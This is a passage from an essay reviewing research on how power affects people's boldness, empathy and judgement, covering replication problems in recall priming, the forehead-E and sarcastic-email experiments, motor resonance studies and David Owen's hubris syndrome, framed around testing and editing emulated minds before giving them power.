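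Wei and Jiao also found that feeling powerful correlates more strongly with approach behaviour in countries with greater power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. They estimate that the correlation rises by 0.004 for each point on a power distance index. The United States scores 40 and China 80, which makes a difference of 0.16, large compared with the average correlation of 0.23. The relation only just held in a check with a newer index. Countries also differ in wealth, law and the kinds of people who take part in studies, so something other than power distance may explain the result. Still, if a ruler's boldness depends partly on how readily people defer, some of what looks like the ruler's disposition is due to the behaviour of the people they rule.

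Bad circumstances can remove power's effect on mood. Leach's doctoral thesis, *Ups and Downs* (2018), reports five studies with 1,046 participants that compared high and low power with a middle or control group. They asked about mood in imagined situations and everyday life, and in response to music and pictures. In neutral and pleasant situations, high power raised people's mood and low power lowered it. In unpleasant situations, neither made a difference. Power seems to affect behaviour mostly through feelings, so it might make a ruler bold in good times but not in a war or a famine.

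The theory's prediction that power makes thinking more automatic has also met contrary evidence. Schmid, Kleiman and Amodio (2015), in *Power Effects on Cognitive Control*, found that power improved performance on a task that required participants to overcome a conflicting response. It did so by strengthening controlled processing rather than by weakening automatic processing. Better control of attention could help a ruler plan a vaccination campaign or a purge more carefully.

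### Whether recall priming works

Wei and Jiao count the essays used in recall priming as a way of producing subjective power. Their larger correlation therefore depends partly on how well recall priming works, and priming in general has replicated poorly.

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, identified 70 close replications of 49 findings. The effect was smaller than in the original study in 94% of them, and only 17% produced a statistically significant result in the original direction. Dai (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion by pooling 351 studies in which participants encountered a prime incidentally, such as the word "church" as a cue to religion. Primed participants differed from unprimed ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, a moderate effect that remained stable under several corrections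 for publication bias.

Close replications are usually a better guide than original studies, because replicators have to follow an existing method, while the original team may have tried several and published the one that worked. But neither review is conclusive about recall priming, because spending several minutes writing about a bad boss could affect a person far more than seeing a word on a screen.

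Some researchers who use recall priming have looked for conditions under which it fails. *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which the method had a weaker or even reversed effect when participants had trouble remembering a suitable episode. One plausible explanation is that people who struggle to recall a time when they had power over anyone conclude that they are not powerful. This could explain some failed replications, but it also makes the method harder to interpret, since an experimenter who does not measure the difficulty of recall can't tell whether the essay made participants feel more powerful or less.

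Theories of power differ on whether feeling powerful weakens self-control, as the approach-inhibition theory suggests, or strengthens it. Heller and Ullrich's *Does Power Increase Self-Control?* (2017) examined this question, but according to its subtitle, episodic priming (also called recall priming) may not answer it.

*Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* also found no effect of power on approach. It repeated a 2009 experiment by Joris Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel with 295 participants instead of 113. The original had reported that influence over others and freedom from other people's influence both affect approach. Stapel admitted in 2011 that he had fabricated research data, so the original should carry no weight here, but the replication is still useful as an independent, direct test of the link.

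These results make recall priming a poor basis for predictions about rulers. It may sometimes change how people feel for a few minutes, but researchers can't reliably predict when. Studies of people in real positions of power don't depend on priming, but Wei and Jiao's figures for objective power give the theory little support.

### High power or low power

A reliable difference between powerful and powerless people may come mostly from the effect of lacking power. Suppose participants with power take six sweets from a bowl and participants without power take four. If people with equal power would also take six, having power changed nothing and lacking it made people hold back. If they would take four, having power made people take more. An experiment can't distinguish these cases without a comparison group of people with equal power.

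Most experiments on power have lacked a control group. In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) examined 399 published studies and found that 257 (64%) compared only high power with low power. Another 17% compared both with a control group. Of the studies that compared a single level of power with a control group, 71 examined high power and three low power. More than half of the studies without a control group nevertheless attributed their results to high power.

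The mistake matters for dampening because candidates for high office are rarely powerless. They already have careers, money and allies, so winning office takes them from moderate power to great power. If most of the measured effect comes from the timidity of powerless people, it is weak evidence of what that change would do to candidates. Sabey's finding that power has larger associations with approach than with inhibition does not solve this problem, because powerless people may also pursue rewards less than everyone else, and that alone would produce an association between power and approach. His university's article nonetheless presents the finding as evidence that feeling powerful pushes people towards action more than feeling powerless pushes them towards caution.

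In two experiments by Schaerer and colleagues, people with high power took more action and people with low power took less, as the theory predicts. But both groups treated others as objects to be used to the same extent, which complicates the theory. The researchers argue that any unequal relationship makes people more competitive and leads them to think about what they can get out of each other. A courtier who sees the king only as a source of favours would fit this account.

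This affects the part of the theory closest to corruption. If both sides of an unequal relationship start to use each other, the cause is the inequality, and changing the ruler's mind would address only half of the problem. The harm would still be lopsided, since only the king can have the courtier executed.

### Illegitimate power

So far the theory has not distinguished between power gained fairly and unfairly. Lammers, Galinsky, Gordijn and Otten tested whether this matters in *Illegitimacy Moderates the Effects of Power on Approach* (2008), which Stapel did not co-author. They reported that powerful people showed more approach than powerless people when the power was legitimate, but that powerless people showed as much approach, or more, when it was illegitimate.

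Such a reversal could arise in two ways. People who hold power unfairly may become cautious because they expect a challenge, which would make usurpers more timid than elected rulers. Or the people under them may become bold because they think resistance is justified, which would change the gap between them and the ruler without changing the ruler. Wei and Jiao left legitimacy to future research, so neither their meta-analysis nor the theory's general success shows how often the reversal occurs.

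A usurper's caution would not necessarily make him kinder. A man who expects a coup may avoid foreign wars and still imprison every general he distrusts. A ruler's approach system would also respond to his own view of his legitimacy rather than the public's, and one who has persuaded himself that history chose him may feel entirely legitimate while most of the country disagrees.

An examiner who tests an emulation by giving a copy of it power would need to match how the emulation was likely to take office. A copy that believed it had won a fair election might respond differently from one that believed it had seized the servers.

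### What the theory offers an editor

The approach system is a poor target for an edit. Psychologists infer it mainly from what people feel, notice and do. Both meta-analyses pooled outcomes of that kind, and neither identifies a set of neurons that an editor could find in an emulation. The system also drives more than corruption, so weakening it would presumably slow down both the governor who bought the boats and the one who paid his brother.

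A narrower target would be the approach system's response to power. Some people are bold before they have any power over others, and that boldness is not corruption by power. If a person's boldness is *b* without power and *b* + *p* with it, dampening should reduce *p* and leave *b* alone. The theory implies that *p* exists and is usually positive, but it does not explain where in the brain *p* comes from or whether an editor could reduce it without also reducing *b*.

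The results on subjective power suggest an edit that would weaken the ruler's feeling of being powerful but leave its knowledge of its power intact. A ruler edited this way would know that it could dismiss any official but would get no particular thrill from it. Nobody has tried anything like this, and it could backfire. Someone who doesn't feel powerful may forget how powerful they seem to others, so the ruler might make a careless joke about a minister and the police might treat the joke as an order.

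An editor could also try to preserve inhibition, so that a ruler with nothing to fear still responds to disapproval as an ordinary citizen would. This might restrain theft and bullying. But the inhibition system responds to threats, and a ruler who is more sensitive to threats may see more plots and punish more people for them.

These edits would all change how strongly a ruler pursues rewards or how easily fear holds it back. The two governors differed only in what they found rewarding, which none of the edits would change.

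## Perspective-taking and motor resonance in people with power

The governor who gave the flood money to his brother's firm may have understood what people in the flooded towns were going through and not cared, or he may never have thought about them. Many psychologists believe that power makes people pay less attention to other minds. If they are right, an editor might be able to restore that attention without changing a ruler's ambition or nerve. Two well-known experiments support the idea, one in which people drew a letter on their foreheads and one that used magnetic pulses to the brain, but both are weaker evidence than popular accounts suggest.

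### Four capacities

Perspective-taking means working out what another person sees, knows, thinks or wants. A poker player does it when she considers what her opponent believes about her cards.

Accuracy in reading emotion is the ability to tell what someone feels from their face, voice or posture. A nurse who notices that a joking patient is afraid has this ability, even if she doesn't know what he is afraid of.

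Compassion is concern for someone who is suffering and a wish to help them. It differs from catching their distress. A passer-by who becomes hysterical at an accident has caught the victim's distress, but may be too upset to help anyone.

Motor resonance is activity in a person's motor system while they watch someone else act. People don't notice it, and it can occur even when the action has no emotional meaning.

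A person can have some of these capacities without the others. A torturer who knows which threat will frighten a prisoner most is good at perspective-taking but has no compassion. The parent of a screaming baby may feel great compassion without knowing what is wrong. People use the word "empathy" for any of the first three capacities and sometimes for the fourth, so the claim that power reduces empathy could mean several things, some of which may be true and others false.

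### The letter on the forehead

In an experiment published in 2006, Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld used recall priming to make some of their 57 students feel powerful and the others powerless, then asked each student to draw a capital E on their own forehead. The students could draw the E to be read from their own side, which made it look backwards to anyone facing them, or to be read by an onlooker. In the powerful group, 33% drew it to be read from their own side, compared with 12% of the powerless group.

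The powerful students were almost three times as likely to ignore the onlooker, but only about a dozen students in total did so. Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in twenty. Two thirds of the powerful students drew the letter so that the onlooker could read it. The gap may also have arisen because the powerless students were unusually careful about how they looked to others.

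It is also unclear whether the drawing measures an inability to take another person's viewpoint or only a habit of not doing so. A student who draws the E so that he can read it himself has shown which viewpoint came to mind first when nobody mentioned one. He could almost certainly draw it the other way if the experimenter asked for a letter she could read. The habit might still matter in a ruler, because rulers make most decisions without being reminded to consider the people affected, but a good adviser might be enough to correct it.

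In another experiment from the same paper, powerful participants made more mistakes in recognising emotions from photographs of faces. A very large replication later retested the paper's experiment about a sarcastic email.

### The sarcastic email

Participants in the email experiment imagined having a bad meal with a colleague at a restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then wrote to the friend that the restaurant had been "marvelous, just marvelous". Participants knew that this was sarcasm, but the friend didn't know how the meal had gone. Participants judged how sincere the friend would think the message was. To judge this well, they had to set aside what they knew about the meal.

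In the original study, 42 students answered after recall priming. The powerful group rated sincerity at 3.74 on average and the powerless group at 4.84. The difference of 0.77 standard deviations is a large effect for writing a short essay. The powerful group seemed to assume that the friend would see the joke because they saw it themselves.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people from 20 North American universities and an online sample. The powerful group averaged 3.75 and the powerless group 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10). Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of the original effect.

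The powerful participants in the two studies gave almost identical answers. Nearly all of the change came from the powerless participants, whose average fell by more than a point. If one of the 2006 groups was unusual, it was probably the powerless one, whose members were oddly good at remembering what the friend didn't know.

The later participants showed a strong Stroop effect in every sample, meaning they were slower to name the colour of a word that spelled a different colour. This suggests they were paying attention, so inattention probably doesn't explain why their results differed from the original. The length of their essays didn't affect the result either, and the project asked the original researchers for advice on its procedures. The essays may have failed to make anyone feel powerful, given the doubts about recall priming that Lammers and colleagues discuss, but the 2006 study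 relied on the same kind of essay.

The replication did not include the forehead drawing. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists *Many Labs 3* as the only replication of the 2006 paper and records it as failed. No comparable test has therefore confirmed or refuted the forehead result. It should carry little weight, because it comes from a small sample and the effect in its companion experiment disappeared in a sample seventy times larger than the original.

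### Whether powerful people read others worse

Power could plausibly make people worse or better at reading others, and *Power and Social Information Processing*, by Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, reviews the arguments for both. People with power control what they need, so they have less reason to study others. They often have many subordinates and little time for each, and they may rely on stereotypes. But someone who wants to keep power has a strong reason to notice who is unhappy. Leaders who read emotions accurately also have more satisfied subordinates and get better ratings from their own superiors.

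The evidence as a whole doesn't show that power makes people worse at reading others. The review relies on a meta-analysis that pooled experiments on power with studies of rank, social class and dominant personality. It found no overall relation between power and how accurately people inferred what someone felt or was like, though powerful people were better at remembering information about someone. Powerful people did worse at inference in experiments with live conversations, but the meta-analysts doubted that result because of problems with the methods.

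Some experiments have found the opposite of what Galinsky and his colleagues reported. In three studies published in 2009, with a total of 306 participants, people with high power judged others more accurately than people with low power. One study gave people high or low positions in a real interaction, one used subtle cues to power, and one used recall priming. Feeling proud and respected explained part of the advantage, perhaps because people who feel secure can focus less on themselves.

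Recall priming has made people worse at reading others in one laboratory and better in another. An unnoticed difference between the experiments may explain the reversal. A simpler explanation is that the essays have little reliable effect on this ability, and small studies sometimes produce large differences by chance.

Studies of people in real organisations can't settle whether power changes how accurately people read others, because people don't gain power at random. Schmid Mast and colleagues note that people higher up in organisations sometimes read others more accurately, and that extraverts who recognise emotions well are more likely to emerge as leaders. So the skill may come before the power. Selection could also hide damage. If a company promotes the people who read others best, and power then reduces their accuracy to the average, a survey would find managers and clerks equally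 accurate and miss the decline.

How well people read others seems to depend more on what they think their power is for than on how much of it they have. Schmid Mast and colleagues suggest that people who see power as a responsibility towards others read them better than people who see it as an opportunity for themselves. In the meta-analysis, people with an empathic and responsible kind of dominance were more accurate. People with an egoistic and aggressive kind were less accurate, but that result wasn't statistically significant. A fourth study from 2009 provides better evidence about causes, because its 157 participants were told which leadership style to identify with. Powerful participants who adopted an empathic style read others better than those who adopted an egoistic one. If a brief instruction can change how well people read others, much of the variation comes from how hard they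 try.

This is a difficulty for an editor looking for damage caused by power, but it helps anyone designing a position of power, because they can state in the job description whether that power is a responsibility.

### What powerful people get wrong

Power may change which mistakes people make about others, even if the number stays the same. According to the review by Schmid Mast and colleagues, powerful people tend to see their own traits in others. In one experiment, participants who tended to be dishonest saw more dishonesty in other people after a high-power prime than after a low-power one. A treacherous ruler who reacted this way would see too much treachery in others, and might believe he was judging them well.

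Powerful people are also less thankful for favours because they suspect, often correctly, that the favours aren't sincere. A minister who praises the king's poetry probably wants something, but the king may be unable to tell whether he wants something for himself or an end to the war. The review also cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.29 between having power and judging others unfavourably, which is in line with the low ratings that Kipnis's student managers gave their workers.

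Insecure power seems to make people quicker to notice anger. In another study that the review describes, people with illegitimate power identified anger in others faster than people with legitimate power. This fits approach-inhibition theory, in which a usurper is cautious. But noticing anger faster would not make him any more likely to ask what caused it.

The review claims that people with power tend to dehumanise those affected by their drastic decisions. This claim deserves less trust because the review cites a 2011 experiment co-written by Diederik Stapel, who has a record of fabricating data. It is safer to leave this experiment out. The idea has some support from a separate study, in which powerful participants described others as having fewer of the qualities unique to humans.

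### Noticing suffering without being moved

Power may affect compassion more than it affects accuracy at reading emotions. In a 2008 study, pairs of strangers told each other face to face about experiences that had caused them suffering. Listeners with a greater sense of their own power felt less distress and less compassion, but they were no worse at detecting what the speaker felt. The researchers thought that these listeners were less interested in forming a relationship with the speaker.

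That pattern is closer to corruption by power than anything in the forehead or email experiments, because it concerns what people want and not just what they notice. But nobody in the study gained power. The researchers measured how powerful people generally felt, and being cold towards strangers may make it easier for someone to get their way and so feel powerful. A listener may also stay calm because they can control their own feelings, which is useful in a doctor and probably in a head of state.

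An examiner could test whether power causes the coldness by giving power to only one of two copies of an emulation and comparing how they respond to hearing the same story.

### Watching a hand squeeze a ball

The best-known brain study of power used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). An experimenter holds a coil against the scalp and sends a brief magnetic pulse into the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. The pulse makes neurons fire, which makes a hand muscle twitch. Electrodes on the skin measure the twitch, which is larger when the motor cortex is more excitable.

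Watching somebody else use their hand normally raises this excitability, so the same pulse produces a larger twitch even though the observer stays still. This increase is the usual TMS measure of motor resonance.

In *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (2014), Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi applied the method to people after recall priming. A comparison group wrote about what they had done the day before, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*. All the participants then watched a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. Those in the powerful group showed less motor resonance than those in the powerless group.

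In a 2019 interview with the editor Howard Kaplan, Sukhvinder Obhi said the experiment grew out of his group's research on unconscious mimicry, such as copying a companion's gestures without noticing. Psychologists had already found that people who feel powerless mimic powerful people a good deal, while powerful people mimic powerless people very little. Obhi's group tested whether activity in the motor system followed the same pattern and found that it did.

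One possible explanation for the result is that powerful participants paid less attention to the video, since a hand squeezing a ball is dull to watch. Another is that the essays reduced resonance by making participants feel independent, which people can feel without having power. A person who remembers being in charge probably also remembers not needing anyone's permission, and Obhi told Kaplan that his group had earlier found less mirroring in people who felt independent and more in those who felt connected to others.

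The warning by Schaerer and colleagues about contrasts between powerful and powerless people applies here too. Obhi told Kaplan that powerful participants had a low motor response and powerless participants had quite active motor cortices, so both groups may have contributed to the gap. But he also described another measure, activity in the left frontal cortex. On that measure, people in a neutral state looked much like powerful people, and the difference seemed to come from the powerless.

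The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people, study says* (2014) reported that scientists wanted someone to repeat the experiment with more participants. The headline overstates the finding, since the participants had not become richer and the experiment didn't measure whether they treated anyone badly.

### Follow-up experiments

Later studies have extended the idea without repeating the original experiment. One used TMS to compare Instagram "leaders", who had more followers than accounts they followed, with users for whom the reverse was true. The leaders showed less motor resonance, which gives the original finding some support that doesn't depend on recall priming. However, having many followers is closer to status than to power, since users can't punish people for unfollowing them. The study also didn't assign users to be leaders, so people who already showed less resonance may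 have been more likely to become leaders. It came from Obhi's laboratory, and a test by an independent team would be a stronger check.

The evidence from brain responses to pain is less clear. A study that Obhi supported recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they watched someone else in pain. Power didn't seem to affect an early signal that researchers associate with the first emotional response. A later signal, associated with more deliberate evaluation, did differ, and the researchers tentatively attributed the difference to low power. If they are right, people who feel powerful still have the initial reaction to another person's pain.

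Other evidence also suggests that the difference between the powerful and the powerless comes from the powerless group. In two experiments, low power impaired people's ability to see a face as a whole, compared with both high power and a control condition. High power did not impair it. This fits poorly with the idea that power makes people blind to others, because the powerful did better than the powerless at one of the first steps in seeing a person.

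Obhi suggested to Kaplan that the effects of power are defaults, and that people who know about them can avoid some of the bad ones. He recommends mindfulness and coaching. This is reasonable for behaviour, since a boss who learns that she interrupts people can stop doing it, but motor resonance may be harder to control. In another experiment, Obhi and Katherine Naish told participants what mirroring was and asked them to increase or decrease it. The participants' efforts made no measurable difference.

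That result is less worrying if people can't raise their motor resonance at will but can easily decide to listen to a subordinate, because motor resonance would then be a poor measure of whether they are listening.

### From resonance to empathy

Hogeveen and colleagues suggest in their abstract that reduced resonance might be one of the mechanisms behind differences in how powerful and powerless people process others. The Association for Psychological Science made a stronger claim, that feeling powerful can impede the brain's empathic functioning. In KMUW's *A Sense of Power Can Do a Number on Your Brain* (2013), Obhi linked mirroring to understanding other people's intentions.

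The link between motor resonance and perspective-taking is plausible in simple cases. Someone who watches a hand close around a cup may use their own motor system to predict that the person will drink. But people understand many actions that they can't perform. A spectator in a wheelchair can see that a gymnast has lost her balance, and a dog owner knows what the dog wants when it stares at the door. Knowing that a clerk is afraid of losing his job depends even less on copying his movements, because the relevant facts include his rent and his age.

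The video also showed no emotion. A person could respond weakly to an anonymous hand but strongly to a crying child, and the experiment would not have detected the response to the child. To show that lost resonance causes lost empathy, researchers would need to change resonance directly while keeping participants' sense of power constant, then measure how well they understand or care about others.

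According to The Varsity, Michael Inzlicht, who co-authored the study, believes that everyone has the mental apparatus for empathy and that using it depends on motivation. If he is right, power is less likely to cause lasting damage. A powerful person who ignores a subordinate would have the ability to empathize but lack the motivation, so an editor who searched for a missing ability would find it intact, and increasing motor resonance would not address the problem.

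An emulation would allow much better measurements. An examiner could read the activity of the emulated motor cortex directly, rather than stimulating it with pulses and measuring muscle twitches, and could check whether that activity affected the parts of the mind that judge what others feel. Even then, resonance would be a good target for dampening only if this effect turned out to be large.

### From empathy to decent conduct

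Even if power did weaken empathy, it wouldn't necessarily make people behave worse. Empathy is strongest towards people who are close by, familiar or similar to oneself. The governor who paid his brother may have felt strong empathy for his brother, who was in debt. More empathy might have made him more generous to his brother but not to strangers whose homes had flooded.

People can also behave well with little feeling. The mild tax inspector from the earlier example may treat everyone fairly because the rules require it and he likes following rules. A judge who can't bear a defendant's tears may give him a lighter sentence than she gives someone equally guilty who doesn't cry. A ruler's decisions mostly affect people the ruler will never meet, so a sense of fairness may do more good than a vivid response to whoever is in the room.

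Empathy may still matter. A person with no concern for others is restrained only by rules or fear of punishment. A ruler can change the rules and has few people to fear, so compassion could be the last restraint left. Compassion also gives people a reason to look for suffering that no rule mentions. These are good arguments for the importance of compassion, but they are much weaker as arguments for motor resonance or the reading of faces.

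### The ruler who reads everyone

Imagine a president who reads people perfectly and doesn't care about them. He knows that one general is ashamed of his drinking, and he keeps the secret in exchange for obedience. Another general would do anything for his daughter, so the president finds her a post abroad where the president's agents guard her. The chief justice longs for her old professor's respect, so the president has the professor write her a warm letter just before an important ruling.

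This man would do well on the tests described above. He would draw the E so the onlooker could read it, realise that the friend can't know the email is sarcastic, and name the emotion in every photograph. His motor cortex might respond normally to a hand squeezing a ball. We couldn't tell from these results how he treats people.

Suppose he has a twin who cares just as little but reads people badly. The twin insults the generals without noticing and promotes flatterers because he thinks they are friends. After two years, the generals agree to oust him. An editor who gave the twin perfect perspective-taking would remove the weakness that led to his fall.

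Galinsky made a similar point when he recommended perspective-taking, telling Snibbe (2007) that "power is the gas, but perspective-taking is the steering wheel". He warned that when leaders ignore other people's views, those people feel betrayed, and some get angry or seek revenge. This is sound advice for anyone who wants to keep power, including a tyrant, because perspective-taking can help a leader pursue harmful goals as well as good ones.

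There is some evidence that people with power use what they know about others in this way. Schmid Mast and colleagues suggest that powerful people may remember more about others because the information could be useful later. This is only a possible explanation, and a manager who remembers the names of her employees' children may simply be kind. But their review also reports that powerful people tend to judge others by how useful they are for reaching a goal.

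A manipulator who reads people well at least punishes fewer innocent people by mistake. Suppose the president and the twin each have 100 senior officials, ten of whom are plotting against him. The twin, who reads people badly, imprisons five plotters and 20 loyal officials. The president imprisons all ten plotters and no one else. But he also destroys the whole opposition, while the twin leaves five plotters free to remove him. Whether the country is better off under the president depends on how bad he is and how much longer he stays in power.

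A simple model shows when people benefit from a ruler who understands them better. Let *a* be how well he understands them, *w* how much he cares about their welfare, and *k* how much he gains from using them against their own interests. If understanding makes him more effective at both helping and exploiting them, the benefit to them is roughly *a*(*w* − *k*). Raising *a* helps them when *w* is greater than *k* and harms them when *w* is smaller. If *w* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.5, so that the ruler cares a little about the people but has more to gain from exploiting them, doubling *a* from 1 to 2 doubles the harm from 0.3 to 0.6.

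Power probably raises *k*, because a president can use other people for far more purposes than a shopkeeper can. So an improvement in perspective-taking that could make a shopkeeper a better neighbour could also make the same person a worse president.

The edit could be very useful for a well-meaning ruler who still has compassion but fails to notice when it applies. For example, a president may close the only clinic in a remote valley with no idea how far away the next one is, when she would have kept it open if she had thought about the people who use it.

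Supporters of the edit might add that understanding people tends to make one care about them. It is harder to hurt a man after imagining his fear in detail. In the model, this would mean raising *a* also raises *w*, and for many people it probably does. Manipulators lack this link, so an editor would have to check for it before improving anything else. An examiner could let a copy of the candidate privately discover that an official is terrified of losing his job, and record what the copy does with the information.

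## Hubris syndrome in political leaders

Hubris syndrome is a proposed pattern of grandiosity, contempt and recklessness that develops after a person has held great power. Recall priming and experiments like Kipnis's cannot show what ten years of governing does to someone's character. If the syndrome is real, it is the clearest example of corruption by power, because a leader who had fairly sound motives and judgement loses them and remains in office for years.

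The idea of hubris syndrome comes from David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary. According to the *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* on his website, he began by studying physical and depressive illness in heads of government, and came to believe that high office itself changed some leaders' personalities. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had called this the intoxication of power. In 2009, Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed criteria for the syndrome in the journal *Brain*, based on a century of US presidents and UK prime ministers.

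### The fourteen features

The psychiatrist Gerald Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, lists the features that Owen and Davidson proposed. A person with the syndrome:

1. sees the world as a place to win glory by using power
2. acts mainly to improve their own image
3. cares too much about image and presentation
4. speaks with messianic zeal
5. treats themselves and their nation or organisation as the same thing (unique)
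6. uses the royal "we" (unique)
7. has too much confidence in themselves
8. shows open contempt for others
9. feels accountable only to history or God
10. is certain that history or God will vindicate them (unique)
11. loses contact with reality
12. is restless and acts on impulse (unique)
13. lets the moral rightness of a cause override its practicality, cost or outcome (unique)
14. governs incompetently because they ignore the details of policy.

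The diagnosis requires at least three features, including at least one of the five that Owen and Davidson call unique because they are not criteria for any personality disorder in DSM-IV, the American psychiatric manual of the time. Of the other nine, seven are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, and two overlap with antisocial or histrionic personality disorder. The person must also have held substantial power for some time before the behaviour developed.

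This is a low threshold. 280 sets of three features satisfy it, and two leaders can qualify without sharing any feature. By comparison, DSM-IV requires five of nine features for narcissistic personality disorder. Some of Owen and Davidson's features also often occur together. A devout prime minister who is too sure of herself, thinks only God can judge her and expects a favourable verdict already has three features, one of them unique to the syndrome, but she may still govern well.

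At least one of the five features is probably not unique to hubris syndrome, because DSM-IV includes impulsivity among its criteria for antisocial personality disorder. A leader could therefore qualify with three features that all have counterparts in older diagnoses.

Gerald Russell objected that none of the 14 features is necessary. He proposed replacing the list with a judgement about whether someone in power is making unwise and risky decisions that harm the people they represent, often as an excessive reaction to stressful events. In his reply, also titled *Psychiatry and politicians*, Owen (2011) welcomed the suggestion and admitted that he had too little psychiatric experience and knowledge. But Russell's version depends even more on what the rater thinks of a leader's policies. Russell wants raters to set politics aside, which is difficult when they have to decide whether a war was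 unwise.

### Judging leaders from biographies

Owen and Davidson could not examine most of their leaders, so they relied on biographies and other accounts. In *Hubris syndrome*, Owen (2008) had already named four heads of government who developed the syndrome: David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, George W. Bush and Tony Blair. The 2009 paper added Neville Chamberlain, bringing the total to five out of fewer than 40 presidents and prime ministers.

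Owen does not apply the term to anyone with an existing mental illness, brain damage or a history of major depression. These exclusions matter because illness alone can make a leader reckless. When Anthony Eden took Britain into the Suez crisis of 1956, he was having bouts of high fever after a failed operation and taking prescribed tablets that combined an amphetamine with a barbiturate. Lyndon Johnson behaved increasingly irrationally in 1965, but he had long suffered from depression, and a 2006 review of presidential biographies concluded that he showed features of bipolar disorder in office.

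Richard Nixon is harder to classify. Drawing on Owen's earlier book, Russell finds strong evidence of hubris syndrome in him, especially after his re-election in 1972, but he is not among the four leaders in Owen's 2008 article. Owen may have left him out because of the anxiety, depression and alcohol misuse that Russell also describes, but in that case Nixon is a poor illustration of the syndrome. The diagnosis is not much use if its supporters can't easily agree on such a well-documented president.

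Lloyd George's case is older and less tied to current politics. According to Russell, Lloyd George led a wartime coalition by talent and conciliation, and in 1918 people acclaimed him as the man who had won the war. He then introduced important social reforms. By 1921 and 1922, however, he had become fascinated by the world stage and was habitually holding international conferences and interfering in the work of senior ministers. Lord Beaverbrook wrote that Lloyd George's virtues had turned into failings and accused him of arrogance. Owen attributes Lloyd George's fall to mistakes caused by hubris.

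This is a retrospective judgement about a man who died in 1945, and the same events can be explained in other ways. Lloyd George depended on Conservative votes, and many Conservatives no longer needed him once the war was over. He also had good reasons to attend peace conferences, given his reputation as a peacemaker. Beaverbrook was not a neutral witness, since he had encouraged the revolt that removed Lloyd George, and he published his account more than 40 years later.

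### Why Owen calls it acquired

Personality disorders usually begin in adolescence or early adulthood. Owen and Davidson describe hubris syndrome as a change that begins later, after a person gains power. In a 2010 lecture to psychiatrists in New York, published as *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2011), Owen said that the syndrome tends to fade as the person loses power. He told *The Psychologist* that it occurs only in people without mental illness whose personalities could have been called normal.

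However, Owen wrote in his reply to Russell that apparently normal people who acquire the syndrome often had hubristic traits long before they led anyone. Russell agrees that traits that help someone gain power can become symptoms when exaggerated. An ambitious young politician who ignores hostile journalists shows useful self-confidence. The same trait may lead her to ignore her own finance minister 20 years later.

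So "acquired" could mean either that office created the contempt and recklessness or that it strengthened traits that were already visible. The second is harder to tell apart from power revealing what a person was always like, because biographers seldom know how a leader would have treated subordinates before having any.

### Counting "we" and "I"

Researchers can use speech to study leaders who would never agree to a psychiatric interview. Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues (2014), in *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, reasoned that four of the 14 features of the syndrome should affect a leader's choice of words. One is the use of the royal "we", as when Thatcher announced in 1989 that "we have become a grandmother".

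Garrard and colleagues compared the parliamentary speeches of Thatcher and Blair, who Owen had said met the criteria, with those of John Major, who did not. Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013) reported that Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" throughout their time in office than Major did at any point in his. Changes in both leaders' language also appeared to follow the course of their hubristic behaviour.

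These two results support different explanations. If the leaders' language changed as they grew more hubristic, that supports an acquired syndrome. But if Thatcher and Blair already said "we" more often than Major when they took office, some of the difference must predate their time in power, and could reflect their personalities or the state of their parties. Major led a deeply divided party, and a prime minister whose colleagues disagree with him has less reason to say "we".

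The study also has more basic weaknesses: it used three leaders, and one of its authors, Owen, had proposed the classification. The royal "we" is one of the syndrome's 14 features, so a high count of "we" is partly a restatement of the diagnosis, not an independent test of it.

Magyari, Pléh and colleagues (2022) carried out a more independent test in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*. They collected 454 short replies and interventions that four Hungarian prime ministers made in parliament between 1998 and 2018, choosing types of speech that speechwriters were unlikely to have written. Hungarian speakers often leave out the pronoun and show the subject in the verb ending, so the researchers counted both first-person pronouns and first-person verb endings. The table gives the share of first-person forms that were plural.

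| Prime minister | Term | Pronouns meaning "we" | Verb endings meaning "we" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán | 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% |
| Péter Medgyessy | 2002–2004 | 31% | 32% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány | 2004–2006 | 23% | 30% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány | 2006–2009 | 54% | 45% |
| Gordon Bajnai | 2009–2010 | 38% | 36% |
| Viktor Orbán | 2010–2014 | 57% | 46% |
| Viktor Orbán | 2014–2018 | 54% | 40% |

Both men who served more than one term said "we" more in their second term, and the overall increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the individual figures are unreliable, though. Gyurcsány's first-term pronoun percentage, for example, comes from only 26 pronouns, about six of which meant "we".

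The amount of power explains the pattern poorly. In 2010, Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in parliament, which let him remove many of the limits on his power. Gyurcsány never had such a majority, yet his use of "we" rose at least as much as Orbán's. Magyari and colleagues conclude that long periods in office, and not only exceptional power, may increase hubris. But a prime minister who has been in office longer has more shared decisions to defend, so "we decided" may simply be accurate.

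Orbán also spent eight years in opposition between his first two terms. If hubris fades out of office and takes years to build up, his use of "we" should have started low in 2010 and then climbed, but averages for whole terms can't show whether it did. His average did not rise further in his third term, consistent with the researchers' expectation that his hubris would stay at its peak.

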